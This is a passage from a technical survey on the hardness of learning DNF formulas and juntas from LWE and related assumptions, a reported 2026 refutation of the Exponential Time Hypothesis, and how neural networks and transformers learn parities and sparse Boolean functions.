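Each row is one term, because "the first position is not 2" means that the second bit of the first block is 0. In general, there is at most one term for each of the 2^k patterns of seed bits. This number does not depend on the length of the seed.

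The K-SAT reduction needs more terms because a single random clause is nearly always true and so carries little information. The reduction has to combine about log n clauses to get a useful label, while one output bit of a generator is already a balanced label. Daniely and Vardi therefore get hardness for DNF formulas with any number of terms that grows with n, however slowly. No result of this kind can use fewer terms, because k-term DNFs are learnable in polynomial time for every constant k.

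They also prove hardness for a simpler distribution, in which every variable is independently 1 with the same probability. This result applies to formulas with n^ε terms, for any constant ε > 0. The probability is not 1/2, so the result does not settle the problem under the uniform distribution.

In 2025, Applebaum, Bui and colleagues proved that DNF formulas are hard to learn if sparse LPN is hard. Sparse LPN resembles a local generator, because each noisy equation involves only a few unknown bits. They needed to assume only that finding the unknown bits is hard, which is weaker than assuming that the labels look random.

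### Learning to decrypt

The newest result uses learning with errors (LWE), which is better studied than the problems above and underlies much of modern cryptography. The secret is a list s of n numbers modulo q. Each equation has n random coefficients, and its right-hand side is the sum of the secret numbers weighted by those coefficients, plus a small random error. The task is to distinguish these equations from ones with random right-hand sides. Vardi sets q = n² and uses errors whose typical size is proportional to √n. For n = 1,000, q is a million and there are 22,020 equations.

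He considers two assumptions, where "solve" means distinguishing the two cases with an advantage of more than 1/10:

- **The weaker assumption.** For some fixed β between 1/2 and 1, no algorithm solves LWE in time 2^O(n^β).
- **The stronger assumption.** No algorithm solves LWE in time 2^o(n), so the exponent must be at least proportional to n for infinitely many n.

LWE is useful for a hardness proof because it gives an encryption scheme, due to Regev, in which anyone can produce labeled examples. The public key is the list of noisy equations. To encrypt a bit, the sender adds up a random subset of the equations modulo q, and adds about q/2 to the right-hand side if the bit is 1. Someone who knows s can evaluate the left-hand side and subtract it from the right. Because the errors are small, the result is close to 0 if the bit is 0 and close to q/2 if it is 1.

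Encrypting random bits therefore gives examples whose labels are given by a fixed function, decryption with the secret s. A learner that can predict these labels breaks the encryption. Klivans and Sherstov had used this idea in 2009 to show that intersections of polynomially many halfspaces are hard to learn.

Decryption involves every coefficient in the encrypted message, so it is not a junta of few variables. Vardi turns it into one by expanding the input. He divides the coefficients into blocks of t numbers and, for each block, lists the weighted sum for every possible value of the corresponding part of the secret. For example, if q = 5 and a block contains the coefficients 3 and 1, its table has 25 entries, one for each pair of possible secret numbers. If the actual pair is 2 and 4, decryption uses that pair's entry, 3 · 2 + 1 · 4 = 10, or 0 modulo 5. The entries change from message to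 message, but decryption always uses the same position in the table.

Decryption now reads only one entry per table. For n = 1,000, q = 1,000,000 and t = 2, it reads 500 entries out of 500 trillion. The reduction can compute the tables without knowing the secret because they include every possibility. Rounding the entries further reduces the number of relevant bits, and is safe because the remaining error is less than q/8, while the two possible centers are nearly q/2 apart.

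An algorithm can use a learner to solve LWE. It takes the given equations as a public key, encrypts random bits, expands the encrypted messages and trains the learner to predict the bits from them. It then tests the learner on a newly encrypted bit. If the equations are genuine, the learner predicts the bit well. If their right-hand sides are random, the encrypted message contains almost no information about the bit, so the learner is right only about half the time.

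### How few variables are enough

Longer blocks leave fewer relevant variables but make the tables much larger. If N is the total number of variables after the expansion, the number of tables is proportional to n log n/log N. Making the junta very small requires N to be nearly exponential in n, so even a learner that runs in time polynomial in N takes time nearly exponential in n. This is why Vardi has to assume that LWE is hard even for algorithms that take much longer than polynomial time.

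Under the stronger assumption, κ-juntas over N variables are not learnable in polynomial time if κ grows faster than

log log N · log log log N.

Under the weaker one, it is enough for κ to be at least proportional to

(log N)^(1/β − 1) · (log log N)².

For β = 2/3, this is √(log N) · (log log N)². For every β above 1/2, the threshold grows more slowly than log N.

A κ-junta is a DNF formula with at most 2^κ terms of width at most κ, so when κ is at most log N, both results apply to polynomial-size DNF formulas with short terms. They complement Daniely and Vardi's result, whose formulas have few but very long terms. Vardi's result is also the first to derive the hardness of improperly learning polynomial-size DNF formulas from LWE.

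The lower bound on the running time is fairly close to the known algorithm. Trying every set of κ variables takes time N^O(κ), and under the stronger assumption, for κ up to about log N, no algorithm can learn κ-juntas in time

N^o(κ/(log κ · log log N)).

For κ = log N, the two exponents differ by a factor of about (log log N)². The same bounds hold for DNF formulas of width κ with at most 2^κ terms. The gap is still large for DNF formulas with long terms. The best known algorithm takes time 2^Õ(N^(1/3)), while a lower bound based on juntas of log N variables can't exceed N^O(log N), because that is enough time to learn these juntas.

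Vardi leaves open whether juntas are hard for every growing κ, and whether similar results hold under the uniform distribution. For that distribution, the evidence of hardness is still mainly that nobody has found a fast algorithm for juntas of log n variables.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) in 1999. It says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) time on formulas with n variables. OpenAI announced a proof that this is false on October 26, 2026, together with a computer-checked version, and Anthropic posted its own proof. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm decides K-SAT for every fixed K, and even counts the satisfying assignments, in time

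2^O(n log log n/√(log n)),

times a polynomial in the size of the formula. The computer-checked proof gives a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the ETH. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, reports a further simplification a month later.

Dias and Lima (2026), in *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation*, explain one of the methods in OpenAI's paper with a small example. The formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (x₂ ∨ x₃) has five satisfying assignments. Its clauses share x₂, so one cannot count the assignments for each clause separately and multiply. Dias and Lima replace x₂ in the second clause with (1 − T)x₂ + T·x₃, for a variable number T. They write each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 when the clause is true and 0 when it is false, multiply the two polynomials, and sum the product over all assignments.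 The total is 5 − 2T.

At T = 1, the second clause depends only on x₃, so the formula splits into two independent parts. One part has three solutions and the other has one, so the formula has 3 × 1 = 3 solutions. This value and the slope of −2 determine the line, which gives the original count, 5, at T = 0. The full method constructs a polynomial for a large formula that splits in this way at several values of T. Most of the work is in keeping the number of values and slopes small.

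The algorithm behind the main theorem improves on exhaustive search only for extremely large formulas. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses. But the ETH is about how running time grows as formulas become arbitrarily large, so an improvement that begins only at this size would still refute it.

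### Learning bounds that lost their support

Some results on learning assumed a version of the ETH for randomized algorithms. The new algorithm refutes this version too, because a deterministic algorithm is a special case of a randomized one. According to *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning Monotone Classes* (Bshouty, 2023), Koch, Strassle and Tan used the randomized ETH to rule out learners that output DNF formulas and run in time n^Õ(log log s). Their theorem covers DNF formulas of size s, decision trees of size s and juntas of log s variables.

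*ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (2026) appeared three months before the refutation. It concerns monotone formulas of size n, which can nest ANDs and ORs to any depth. Under the randomized ETH, learning them takes time n^Ω(log n) if the hypothesis must be a monotone circuit of size at most n^((log n)^(1−ε)), for any constant ε > 0.

Both theorems remain valid implications, but their assumption is false. Their conclusions may still be true, since a faster algorithm for 3-SAT does not by itself give a faster learner. The proof that DNF formulas are hard to learn properly assumes only NP ≠ RP, so it is unaffected.

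*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing the ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt stated in 1990. Under SH, for every constant ε > 0, no algorithm decides whether CNF formulas of length L are satisfiable in time 2^(L^(1−ε)). The new algorithm does not contradict this, because n log log n/√(log n) eventually exceeds n^c for every constant c < 1. Many lower bounds based on the ETH still hold under SH with a slightly smaller exponent.

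How much SH could restore in learning theory depends on the bound. A running time of n^(log n) equals 2^((log n)²). If a proof turns a 3-SAT formula of size about (log n)² into a learning problem over n variables, SH gives a lower bound of about n^((log n)^(1−ε)), which is still superpolynomial. The bound from Koch and colleagues is more easily lost. For s = n, its exponent exceeds a polynomial's by a factor of only about log log n, and Brunner and colleagues note that SH cannot preserve logarithmic factors in the exponent.

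A more precise hypothesis might preserve them. Brunner and colleagues describe one that Xiaoyu Li proposed in a note on what the refutation means for learning theory. Under Li's hypothesis, for a chosen constant c, no randomized algorithm decides whether CNF formulas of length L are satisfiable in time 2^(L/(log L)^c). The new algorithms refute this for c < 1/2, and it remains open for larger c.

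For decision trees, LWE supports a stronger conclusion than the ETH does. For trees with N variables and N leaves, the stronger LWE assumption rules out learning in time N^o(log N/(log log N)²), whatever hypotheses the learner uses. This bound is far above N^Õ(log log N).

### Whether the other assumptions are safe

The assumptions behind the hardness of improperly learning DNFs differ in how much time they rule out:

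| Problem assumed to be hard | Running time ruled out | Hard to learn as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Refuting random K-SAT | polynomial | DNFs with more than logarithmically many terms |
| Breaking local generators | polynomial | DNFs with any growing number of terms |
| Sparse LPN | polynomial | DNFs of polynomial size |
| LWE, weaker assumption | 2^O(n^β) | DNFs of width (log N)^(1/β−1) · (log log N)² |
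| LWE, stronger assumption | 2^o(n) | DNFs of width above log log N · log log log N |

The new algorithm solves every K-SAT formula, including random ones, but its running time is far from polynomial, so it doesn't contradict the assumption of Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz. An assumption that refuting random K-SAT takes 2^Ω(n) time for some fixed K would now be false.

The algorithm doesn't solve LWE quickly either. Computational Complexity points out that it gives nothing new for problems such as Subset Sum, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. The same is true of LWE, where each equation involves n unknown numbers and splitting it into clauses of three literals requires at least about n extra variables. With more than n equations, the formula has more than n² variables, and the algorithm takes longer than trying every secret.

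Still, the stronger LWE assumption has the same form as the ETH, so an equally small improvement in the exponent would refute it. Hu's algorithm achieves 2^Θ(n/log log n) for some variants of LWE. If an algorithm did the same for the modulus and error size that Vardi uses, the stronger assumption would be false. Such an algorithm would not refute the weaker assumption, because n/log log n grows faster than n^β for every β below 1. The weaker assumption is enough to imply that DNF formulas of polynomial size have no polynomial-time learner, and Vardi needs it to hold for only one value of β, such as 0.51.

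Attacks that exploit the algebraic structure of the equations in standards such as ML-KEM do not apply to Vardi's version, because all its coefficients are independent and random.

A fast quantum algorithm for plain LWE would weaken the evidence but not directly contradict it, because Vardi's assumptions concern ordinary randomized algorithms. One reason to believe them is a theorem that LWE is hard on random instances if certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, even for quantum computers. An example is estimating the length of the shortest nonzero vector in a regular grid of points in n dimensions. A fast quantum algorithm for LWE would show that quantum computers can solve these problems quickly.

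## Neural networks trained on parities, conjunctions and DNFs

A small neural network can represent any conjunction, parity or short DNF formula. But training usually relies on averages over examples, so statistical query (SQ) theory predicts that it will find conjunctions easily and large parities almost never. Experiments on small parities fit this prediction, although the argument behind it has a gap.

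A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds the results and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A common activation function is ReLU, which returns the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Neurons in one layer pass their outputs to the next layer, and the last layer outputs the prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the label. The gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each weight increases. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) does the same but estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step.

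### Gradients as statistical queries

The gradient for a single weight on one example is a number that depends only on the input, the label and the current weights. Its average over many examples is therefore the answer to a statistical query, and each training step for a network with a million weights uses a million such queries. The query's tolerance accounts for sampling and rounding errors.

Suppose that labels are ±1 and the loss is half the squared difference between the network's output f(x) and the label y. Let g(x) be the rate at which the output changes with the weight. The gradient is then

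average of f(x)g(x) − average of y · g(x).

The first average doesn't involve the labels. If the target is a parity, the second average is the target's correlation with g. As in the SQ lower bound, the squares of these correlations over all parities add up to at most 1 if g stays between −1 and 1. If the target is equally likely to be any of M parities, the typical size of the second average is therefore at most 1/√M.

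| Possible targets | Number M | Typical signal, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 50 variables | 19,600 | 0.007 |
| 10 of 100 variables | 1.7 × 10^13 | 0.0000002 |
| 50 of 100 variables | 1.0 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^(−15) |

An average over m examples has a random error of about 1/√m, so it takes about M examples to detect a signal of this size. Some weights may have a stronger signal, but by the same bound, a million weights over a million steps can have correlations above 0.001 with at most 10^18 parities, less than one in a trillion of all parities of 100 variables. For any other target, removing the second average would change the gradients by at most 0.001, so training may learn nothing about the target.

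Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, prove a version of this for gradients with random noise. They show that the accuracy is at most

1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise, and J measures how far the gradients would move the weights if the labels were coin flips. C is the average squared correlation between two randomly chosen targets. For parities, C is 1/M, the probability that the two targets are the same. With all parities of 100 variables and very large batches, the last factor is about 3 × 10^(−8), so J/σ must exceed 300,000 for the bound to allow even 51% accuracy.

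This bound holds for any initial weights if the target is random. It also holds for a typical fixed parity if the initial weights are random, because random weights have the same distribution for every variable.

### Which functions should be easy

A conjunction is a halfspace, so one neuron can represent it. If all the weights start at 0, the first gradient for each weight is proportional to the correlation of its variable with the labels. Under the uniform distribution, only the variables in the conjunction have a nonzero correlation, so the first step moves only their weights. The logistic loss, a standard choice for yes-or-no labels, is convex in the weights of a single neuron, so gradient descent cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

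There are roughly n^k possible parities of k of n variables, and the computation needed for training should grow at a similar rate. Abbe and Sandon conclude that noisy gradient descent with large batches can learn random parities of k variables in polynomial time only if k is constant. Parities of about half the variables should be infeasible to learn this way, although Gaussian elimination finds them from little more than n examples.

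### Small batches and precise gradients

When the batch contains a single example, the 1/m term in the bound above is 1, so the bound is trivial. SGD can learn every parity in this case, because the gradient on a single example can reveal the example itself. Abbe and Sandon use this to make SGD imitate any efficient learning algorithm. They choose initial weights that don't depend on the target and that make the updates store each example in the weights, then carry out the algorithm's steps. For parities, the algorithm is Gaussian elimination. The network tolerates a limited amount of noise in the gradients.

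Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, extended this to larger batches. The average of a 0–1 function over b examples is always a multiple of 1/b. If the error is below 1/(2b), rounding recovers the exact number of examples on which the function equals 1. The learner can use such counts to extract a single random example:

1. Start with an empty string of bits, and draw a fresh batch.
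2. Count how many examples in the batch begin with the current string, and how many of those have a 1 at each later position.
3. If exactly one example begins with the string, the counts are all 0 or 1 and spell out the rest of that example. Output it.
4. If several do, add a 0 or a 1 to the string, with probabilities given by the counts for the next position. If none do, leave the string as it is. Return to step 2 with a fresh batch.

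The label counts as one of the bits. On average, the process needs a number of batches proportional to n.

Let b be the batch size and ρ the precision of the gradients, relative to a largest allowed value of 1. Abbe and colleagues show that if bρ is below 1/8, SGD can match any learner that uses examples. If bρ² exceeds a constant times the logarithm of the product of the number of weights and the number of steps, SGD can do no more than an SQ learner. With ρ = 0.01, the first condition holds for batches of up to 12 examples. For a million weights and a million steps, the second requires batches of at least a few hundred thousand examples, if the constant is about 1. The theorems don't determine what SGD can learn with batch sizes between these two ranges.

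The SQ lower bound therefore doesn't formally cover much of ordinary training. Standard 32-bit arithmetic has a relative precision of about 10^(−7), which is precise enough to meet the first condition even with a batch of 1,000 examples. But the networks in these proofs have carefully designed initial weights, and there is no reason to expect networks with random initial weights to carry out Gaussian elimination. Abbe and Sandon conjecture that with random initial weights, SGD fails whenever the target's correlation with the output of a random network is small enough, even with exact gradients.

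### Training on sparse parities

In 2022, Barak, Edelman and colleagues, in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, tested how well ordinary training finds sparse parities. They used uniformly random inputs, correct labels and fresh examples at every step, and tried several kinds of network:

| Network | Versions tested |
|---|---|
| Two layers with ReLU | 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons |
| Two layers, activation z^k | 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons |
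| One neuron | zigzag, oscillating polynomial or sine activation |
| PolyNet | product of k weighted sums of the inputs |
| Transformer | simplified version, trained with the Adam optimizer |

The main experiments used parities of two, three and four variables out of 10, 20 and 30, with batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. They also varied the loss function and the distribution of the initial weights. For every combination, at least 5 of 25 runs reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps at the best of four learning rates. The only exceptions were the transformer and the narrowest two-layer networks, which needed batches of at least 16 examples.

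On small problems, the number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), where α is a small constant that depends on the network. For larger n, the exponent increased when the learning rate stayed constant.

These problems are small enough that a computer can try all 27,405 ways to choose four variables out of 30 in well under a second. The experiments are still informative because training time depended on k even though the networks had no built-in preference for sparse functions.

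The networks also learned from noisy labels, so they were not secretly performing Gaussian elimination. Barak and colleagues trained a network with 100 ReLU neurons on parities of three of 50 variables. Even with 49% of the labels flipped at random, it learned to predict the correct labels, though it needed many more steps. Estimating an average when a fraction η of the labels is flipped usually takes 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples, which is about 2,500 times as many at this noise rate.

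### Progress behind a flat loss

In most of these experiments the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell suddenly. Barak and colleagues found that SGD behaved differently from a random search, although a random search would also produce this pattern. A random search would sometimes succeed almost immediately, but they saw no such case in a million runs. Runs with the same initial weights but different examples took similar amounts of time. Making the network much wider did not speed up training in proportion, as running many random searches in parallel would.

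Their explanation is that the gradient contains a weak signal from the start. An example is a single ReLU neuron whose weights are all 1, with the loss −y · f(x). The slope of ReLU is 1 when the coordinates of x have a positive sum and 0 when they have a negative sum. The gradient for the weight of xᵢ is therefore minus the average of y · xᵢ, with the product counted as 0 whenever the sum is negative.

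The label y is the product of the k hidden variables. The product y · xᵢ is a parity of k − 1 variables if xᵢ is hidden, because xᵢ cancels, and a parity of k + 1 variables otherwise. The gradients are therefore Fourier coefficients of the function that indicates whether more than half of the inputs are +1, and this function has larger coefficients for smaller parities. For n = 51 and k = 4, the gradient has size 0.00115 for hidden variables and 0.00007 for the others.

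Detecting this difference in one averaged gradient would take several million examples, but SGD can accumulate it over many steps. Each step adds a small push to the hidden variables' weights and a much larger random error. Over t steps, the total push grows in proportion to t, but the total error grows only in proportion to √t. Accuracy barely changes during this time, because the network can't predict a parity until it has all of the parity's variables roughly right. Barak and colleagues still detected the progress by tracking how far the weights had moved from their starting values. The largest movement grew steadily while the loss was flat, and this growth clearly differed from that in a network trained on random labels.

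They also analyzed a simplified PolyNet, which shows why the final drop is so sudden. Its variables are divided into k blocks, each containing one hidden variable, and it outputs the product of the blocks' weighted sums. With exact gradients, only the hidden variables' weights change, and each grows at a rate equal to the product of the others. For k = 3, with every weight starting at 1, a hidden variable's weight v grows at rate v², so at time t it equals 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. If each block has 1,000 variables, the error falls to 49% only when v is about 11, because until then the other 999 weights together usually outweigh it. By that point t is 0.91, so the network spends 91% of its training time with an error above 49%.

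Barak and colleagues proved that training an ordinary two-layer ReLU network succeeds if k is even, the initial weights are ±1 and each batch contains about n^k examples. A single step on a batch that large is enough to identify the hidden variables. Training also succeeded in experiments with small batches and other initial weights, but no proof covers those cases.

### Shortening the plateau

If a network trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples, the flat period can take another form, called grokking. The network soon fits all the training examples but labels new ones no better than chance. Much later, its accuracy on them rises sharply. Barak and colleagues saw this with parities when the training set was neither very small nor very large.

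Saheb Pasand and Dohmatob (2025), in *Egalitarian Gradient Descent*, attribute such delays to uneven speeds of learning. Suppose a linear model has one input with variance 1 and another with variance 0.001. With a learning rate of 0.1, the error in the second input's weight shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so reducing it by a factor of 2.7 takes about 10,000 steps. If the updates compensate for the difference in variance, the same reduction takes about 10 steps.

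Their method, egalitarian gradient descent, does something similar for a whole layer of neurons. The layer's gradient is a matrix, and a singular value decomposition splits it into directions, each with its own strength. The method keeps the directions but sets all the strengths to 1. They tested it with two-layer ReLU networks on parities of two out of 400 variables, three out of 100, and four out of 50. Networks trained this way left the plateau after a few passes through the training data, while those trained with plain SGD stayed there much longer.

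The method computes its updates from the same averages as ordinary gradient descent, so it has the same limits when batches are large and precision is low. The tests cover only cases that brute force can solve quickly, since the hardest has 230,300 possible sets to check. They show that plain SGD is slower than it needs to be on sparse parities, but they don't show that the method can learn dense ones.

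Greater width can also save time if the neurons differ enough from one another. Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, measure this difference by "effective width", the number of independent directions needed to approximate all the neurons' responses. A million nearly identical neurons have a small effective width, which may be why adding neurons helped so little in the earlier experiments.

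Their construction gives each neuron a pool of s variables. A neuron can detect a hidden variable if its pool contains the other k − 1. The signal has size about s^(−(k−1)/2), so smaller pools give a stronger signal and need only about s^(k−1) examples. But more pools are then necessary to cover every possible set of k − 1 variables, about (n/s)^(k−1) of them. The product of the two numbers is always about

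n^(k−1).

Ignoring constants and logarithms, for parities of three out of 100 variables, one neuron that uses all the variables needs on the order of 10,000 examples, while 100 neurons with pools of 10 variables need on the order of 100 each.

Singh and colleagues prove that this trade-off is close to the best possible in a model where an adversary can hide any gradient below a given tolerance. Converting the tolerance into a number of examples requires the further assumption that the network changes little while evidence accumulates. In their experiments with parities of three variables out of 5 to 11, the effective width summed over all training steps grew roughly as n², as predicted. But 11 variables allow only 165 sets of three, so these experiments provide little evidence about large problems.

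### Flat regions without bad minima

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target can be hard to learn even without bad local minima. At a bad local minimum, every small change to the weights increases the loss, but a better solution exists elsewhere. A common explanation for failed training is that gradient descent gets stuck at such a point.

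In a tree tensor network, each node combines the vectors it receives in a way that is linear in each of them separately. If 0 is written as (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1), a node can compute the AND, OR or parity of two bits. These networks can therefore represent any read-once formula (one in which each variable appears at most once), including the parity of any set of variables.

Furman and colleagues prove that, for the squared loss and any target the network can represent, a local minimum is always global if no smaller weights give the same function. They checked the proof by computer. The condition on the weights is mild, because gradient descent with infinitely small steps preserves it if it holds at the start.

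Yet the SQ lower bound for parities applies to these networks too. The difficulty may come from saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. Suppose the target is the parity of all n variables and every entry in the network is 1/2, so that it gives both labels equal weight on every input. Near an ordinary saddle point, moving a distance r can reduce the loss by about r². Here, it reduces the loss by at most a constant times r^(n/2+1). For n = 64 and r = 0.1, that power is 10^(−33), so gradient descent would have almost no downward slope to follow. The theorem covers only the loss near this point and doesn't show that training must pass through it.

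### Learning a few variables at a time

Large parities are hard for gradient descent because the labels don't correlate with any smaller set of the parity's variables. Other functions of the same variables can be learned in steps, starting with smaller sets that do correlate with the labels. *SGD learning on neural networks* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2023) measures this difference with a quantity called the leap.

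Every Boolean function is a weighted sum of parities. If the parities with nonzero weights are listed in some order, each one adds some number of variables that haven't appeared earlier in the list. The function's leap is the largest number added by any one parity, in the order that makes this largest number as small as possible.

In ±1 notation, the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, because each product adds one new variable to the previous one. The parity x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because all three variables appear at once. For the first function, the network can find x₁ from its correlation with the target. Once the network treats x₁ = 1 and x₁ = −1 differently, it can find x₂ from its correlation with the target in each case, because x₁x₂ is x₂ in the first case and −x₂ in the second. It can then find x₃ the same way.

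Abbe and colleagues conjecture that for functions of a few variables and uniformly random inputs, training takes about

n^max(leap, 2)

time, ignoring logarithmic factors. For 1,000 variables, that is about a million for the first function and a billion for the parity. They proved a version for two-layer networks and certain functions of normally distributed inputs, under technical conditions on how SGD runs. The network in the proof learns the relevant variables in stages, moving from one saddle point to the next.

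An AND of three variables has a leap of 1, because it is correlated with each variable. Every monotone function also has a leap of 1. The function that equals 1 exactly when x₂ differs from both x₁ and x₃ has a leap of 2, because it is correlated only with pairs of variables. The leap depends only on which correlations are nonzero, so it is a poor guide to how hard functions of many variables are to learn. For example, a long AND has a leap of 1 even though its correlations with single variables are tiny.

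### Biased inputs and curricula

A parity gives no hint of its individual variables only because every input is equally likely. Suppose instead that the variables are independent and each has mean μ in ±1 notation. The product of k hidden variables then has mean μ^k. Multiplying it by one of those variables leaves k − 1 of them, with mean μ^(k−1). The covariance between the parity and each of its variables is therefore

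μ^(k−1) − μ^k · μ = μ^(k−1)(1 − μ²),

and for every other variable it is 0. For k = 3 and μ = 0.5, this is about 0.19, which a few hundred examples are enough to detect.

The best value of μ is √((k − 1)/(k + 1)), which gets closer to 1 as the parity gets larger:

| Variables in the parity | Covariance at μ = 0.5 | Best μ | Covariance at best μ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.0015 | 0.90 | 0.074 |
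| 20 | 0.0000014 | 0.95 | 0.037 |
| 50 | 1.3 × 10^(−15) | 0.98 | 0.015 |

With a suitable bias, the signal shrinks only in proportion to 1/k, so a method that relies on averages can learn even a parity of 50 variables. Barak and colleagues cite several proofs that networks can learn parities efficiently when the inputs are not uniform, and say they chose uniform inputs because these are hard.

Someone who controls the training data could therefore start with biased inputs and switch to uniform ones once the network has found the relevant variables. This is a simple curriculum, a plan that presents easier tasks first.

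A curriculum can also reveal part of the answer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (Amani, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a chain of parities. The model receives 16 bits and must write 16 pairs of bits. It may choose the first bit of each pair freely, but the second must be the parity of that bit, the matching input bit and the second bit of the previous pair. A model that guesses gets the whole chain right about once in 65,536 attempts.

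Amani and colleagues first trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 1B, on 1,024 solved examples, which taught it the format but not the rule. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, then made no progress because the model almost never produced one. Their method instead gives the model most of a correct solution and rewards it for completing the rest. When only the last pair is missing, a guess is right half the time. As the model improves, the method reveals less of each solution. The model learned the whole task this way in fewer than 700 training iterations.

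They suggest that the free bits also help. The model can try both values of a free bit with everything else unchanged, and learn from the rewards that the next bit must change with it. Membership queries give a learner the same advantage.

### What to expect for DNF formulas

A network can represent any DNF formula with one neuron per term and an output neuron that computes their OR. Whether training can find such a network depends on the correlations that the formula produces. Take (x₁ ∧ x₂) ∨ (x₃ ∧ x₄), a read-once formula that Furman and colleagues use to show how a tree tensor network can represent logic. Under the uniform distribution, its correlations are:

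| Correlation with | Value |
|---|---|
| Any one of the four variables | 3/8 |
| Parity of two variables in the same term | −3/8 |
| Parity of two variables in different terms | 1/8 |
| Any parity that includes an irrelevant variable | 0 |

The label's correlation with each variable shows which variables matter, and its correlation with each pair shows which variables are in the same term. This also holds for larger read-once formulas whose terms are not too long. With 88 terms of seven variables each, the correlation is about 0.008 for a single variable, −0.008 for a pair in the same term and 0.00006 for a pair in different terms. Several hundred thousand examples are enough to find all the terms this way. Gradient descent therefore has a usable signal from the start, and the theory gives no reason for it to fail.

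A network that perfectly predicts the output of a DNF formula need not have one neuron for each term, because the labels determine only the function, which many different sets of weights can compute. A neuron may respond to parts of several terms, while later neurons correct for the overlap. A match between the network's weights and the formula would therefore be stronger evidence that it has recovered the terms than perfect accuracy is.

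Other DNF formulas of similar size should be far harder. Parities of 10 out of 1,000 variables have DNF formulas with only 512 terms, but the typical signal in a gradient is at most 2 × 10^(−12), far too small to detect by averaging. The number of terms is therefore a poor guide to how hard a formula is for a network to learn. Correlations between small groups of the formula's variables and the labels matter more.

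Small batches and precise gradients could in principle avoid the limits of averaging, but would not make all DNF formulas learnable. A computer can simulate SGD on a polynomial-size network in polynomial time, so any limit on efficient learning algorithms also applies to SGD. If Vardi's assumption about noisy linear equations is correct, there are distributions and polynomial-size DNF formulas that no network trained this way can learn, whatever its architecture or initial weights.

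## Transformers learning from prompts and from intermediate steps

Language models are transformers, a type of neural network in which each position in a sequence gathers information from other positions. A transformer trained on labels alone has the same difficulty with large parities as other networks. But transformers can learn a function from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights, or from worked solutions that show intermediate steps. Such solutions can make even large parities and DNF formulas easy to learn, unless the steps come from an unhelpful mixture of sources.

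### Sensitivity

The sensitivity of a function at an input is the number of variables that would change the output if flipped on their own. For three variables:

| Inputs | Sensitivity of the AND | Sensitivity of the parity |
|---|---|---|
| 111 | 3 | 3 |
| 011, 101, 110 | 1 each | 3 each |
| The other four | 0 | 3 each |
| Average over all eight | 0.75 | 3 |

Irrelevant variables add nothing, so these averages stay the same if the three variables are part of a longer input. A random function of n variables has average sensitivity of about n/2, because flipping a variable changes the output half the time.

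DNF formulas with short terms have low average sensitivity, however many terms they have. Suppose each term has at most w literals. At a positive input some term is true, and flipping a bit can change the output only if it makes that term false, so the sensitivity there is at most w. Each flip that changes the output connects one positive and one negative input, so the negative inputs have the same total sensitivity as the positive ones. The average over all inputs is therefore at most 2w.

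### Why transformers favor low sensitivity

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues, 2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, recurrent networks that read an input one symbol at a time and update a memory. Untrained transformers with random weights tended to compute less sensitive functions than untrained LSTMs did. The researchers then trained both on 1,000 strings of 40 bits with random labels until they fit every label. Many functions fit such data, and the transformers learned less sensitive ones than the LSTMs did.

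The two kinds of network also succeeded on different parities. With 30,000 examples, LSTMs learned the parity of all 40 bits, which takes only one bit of memory to compute, but did no better than chance on new examples when the parity depended on only 4 of those bits. Transformers failed on the full parity but learned the sparse one, even when up to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain why high sensitivity makes a function hard for transformers. A transformer combines positions by taking weighted averages. In an even average over 1,000 bits, flipping one bit changes the result by only 0.001, but to compute parity the network must turn this small change into the opposite output. Layer normalization, which rescales each vector to a standard size, can magnify small differences, but it does so by a large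 factor only if the vector's entries are nearly equal beforehand. A tiny change to the network's weights can destroy this near-equality.

Their theorem measures how much the output changes, on average, when all the weights move slightly in a random direction. For wide enough transformers with ±1 outputs and very long inputs, the average squared change is at least about

average sensitivity / n.

For the parity of all n bits, this ratio is 1, so even a tiny error in the weights ruins the solution. For a parity of a fixed number of variables, or for the majority function, which outputs the more common bit, the ratio approaches 0 as n grows. When Hahn and Rofin trained transformers on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for the full parity became steadily more fragile as the input grew, while those for majority stayed far more robust. The theorem describes the region around a solution and doesn't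 predict the path training will take.

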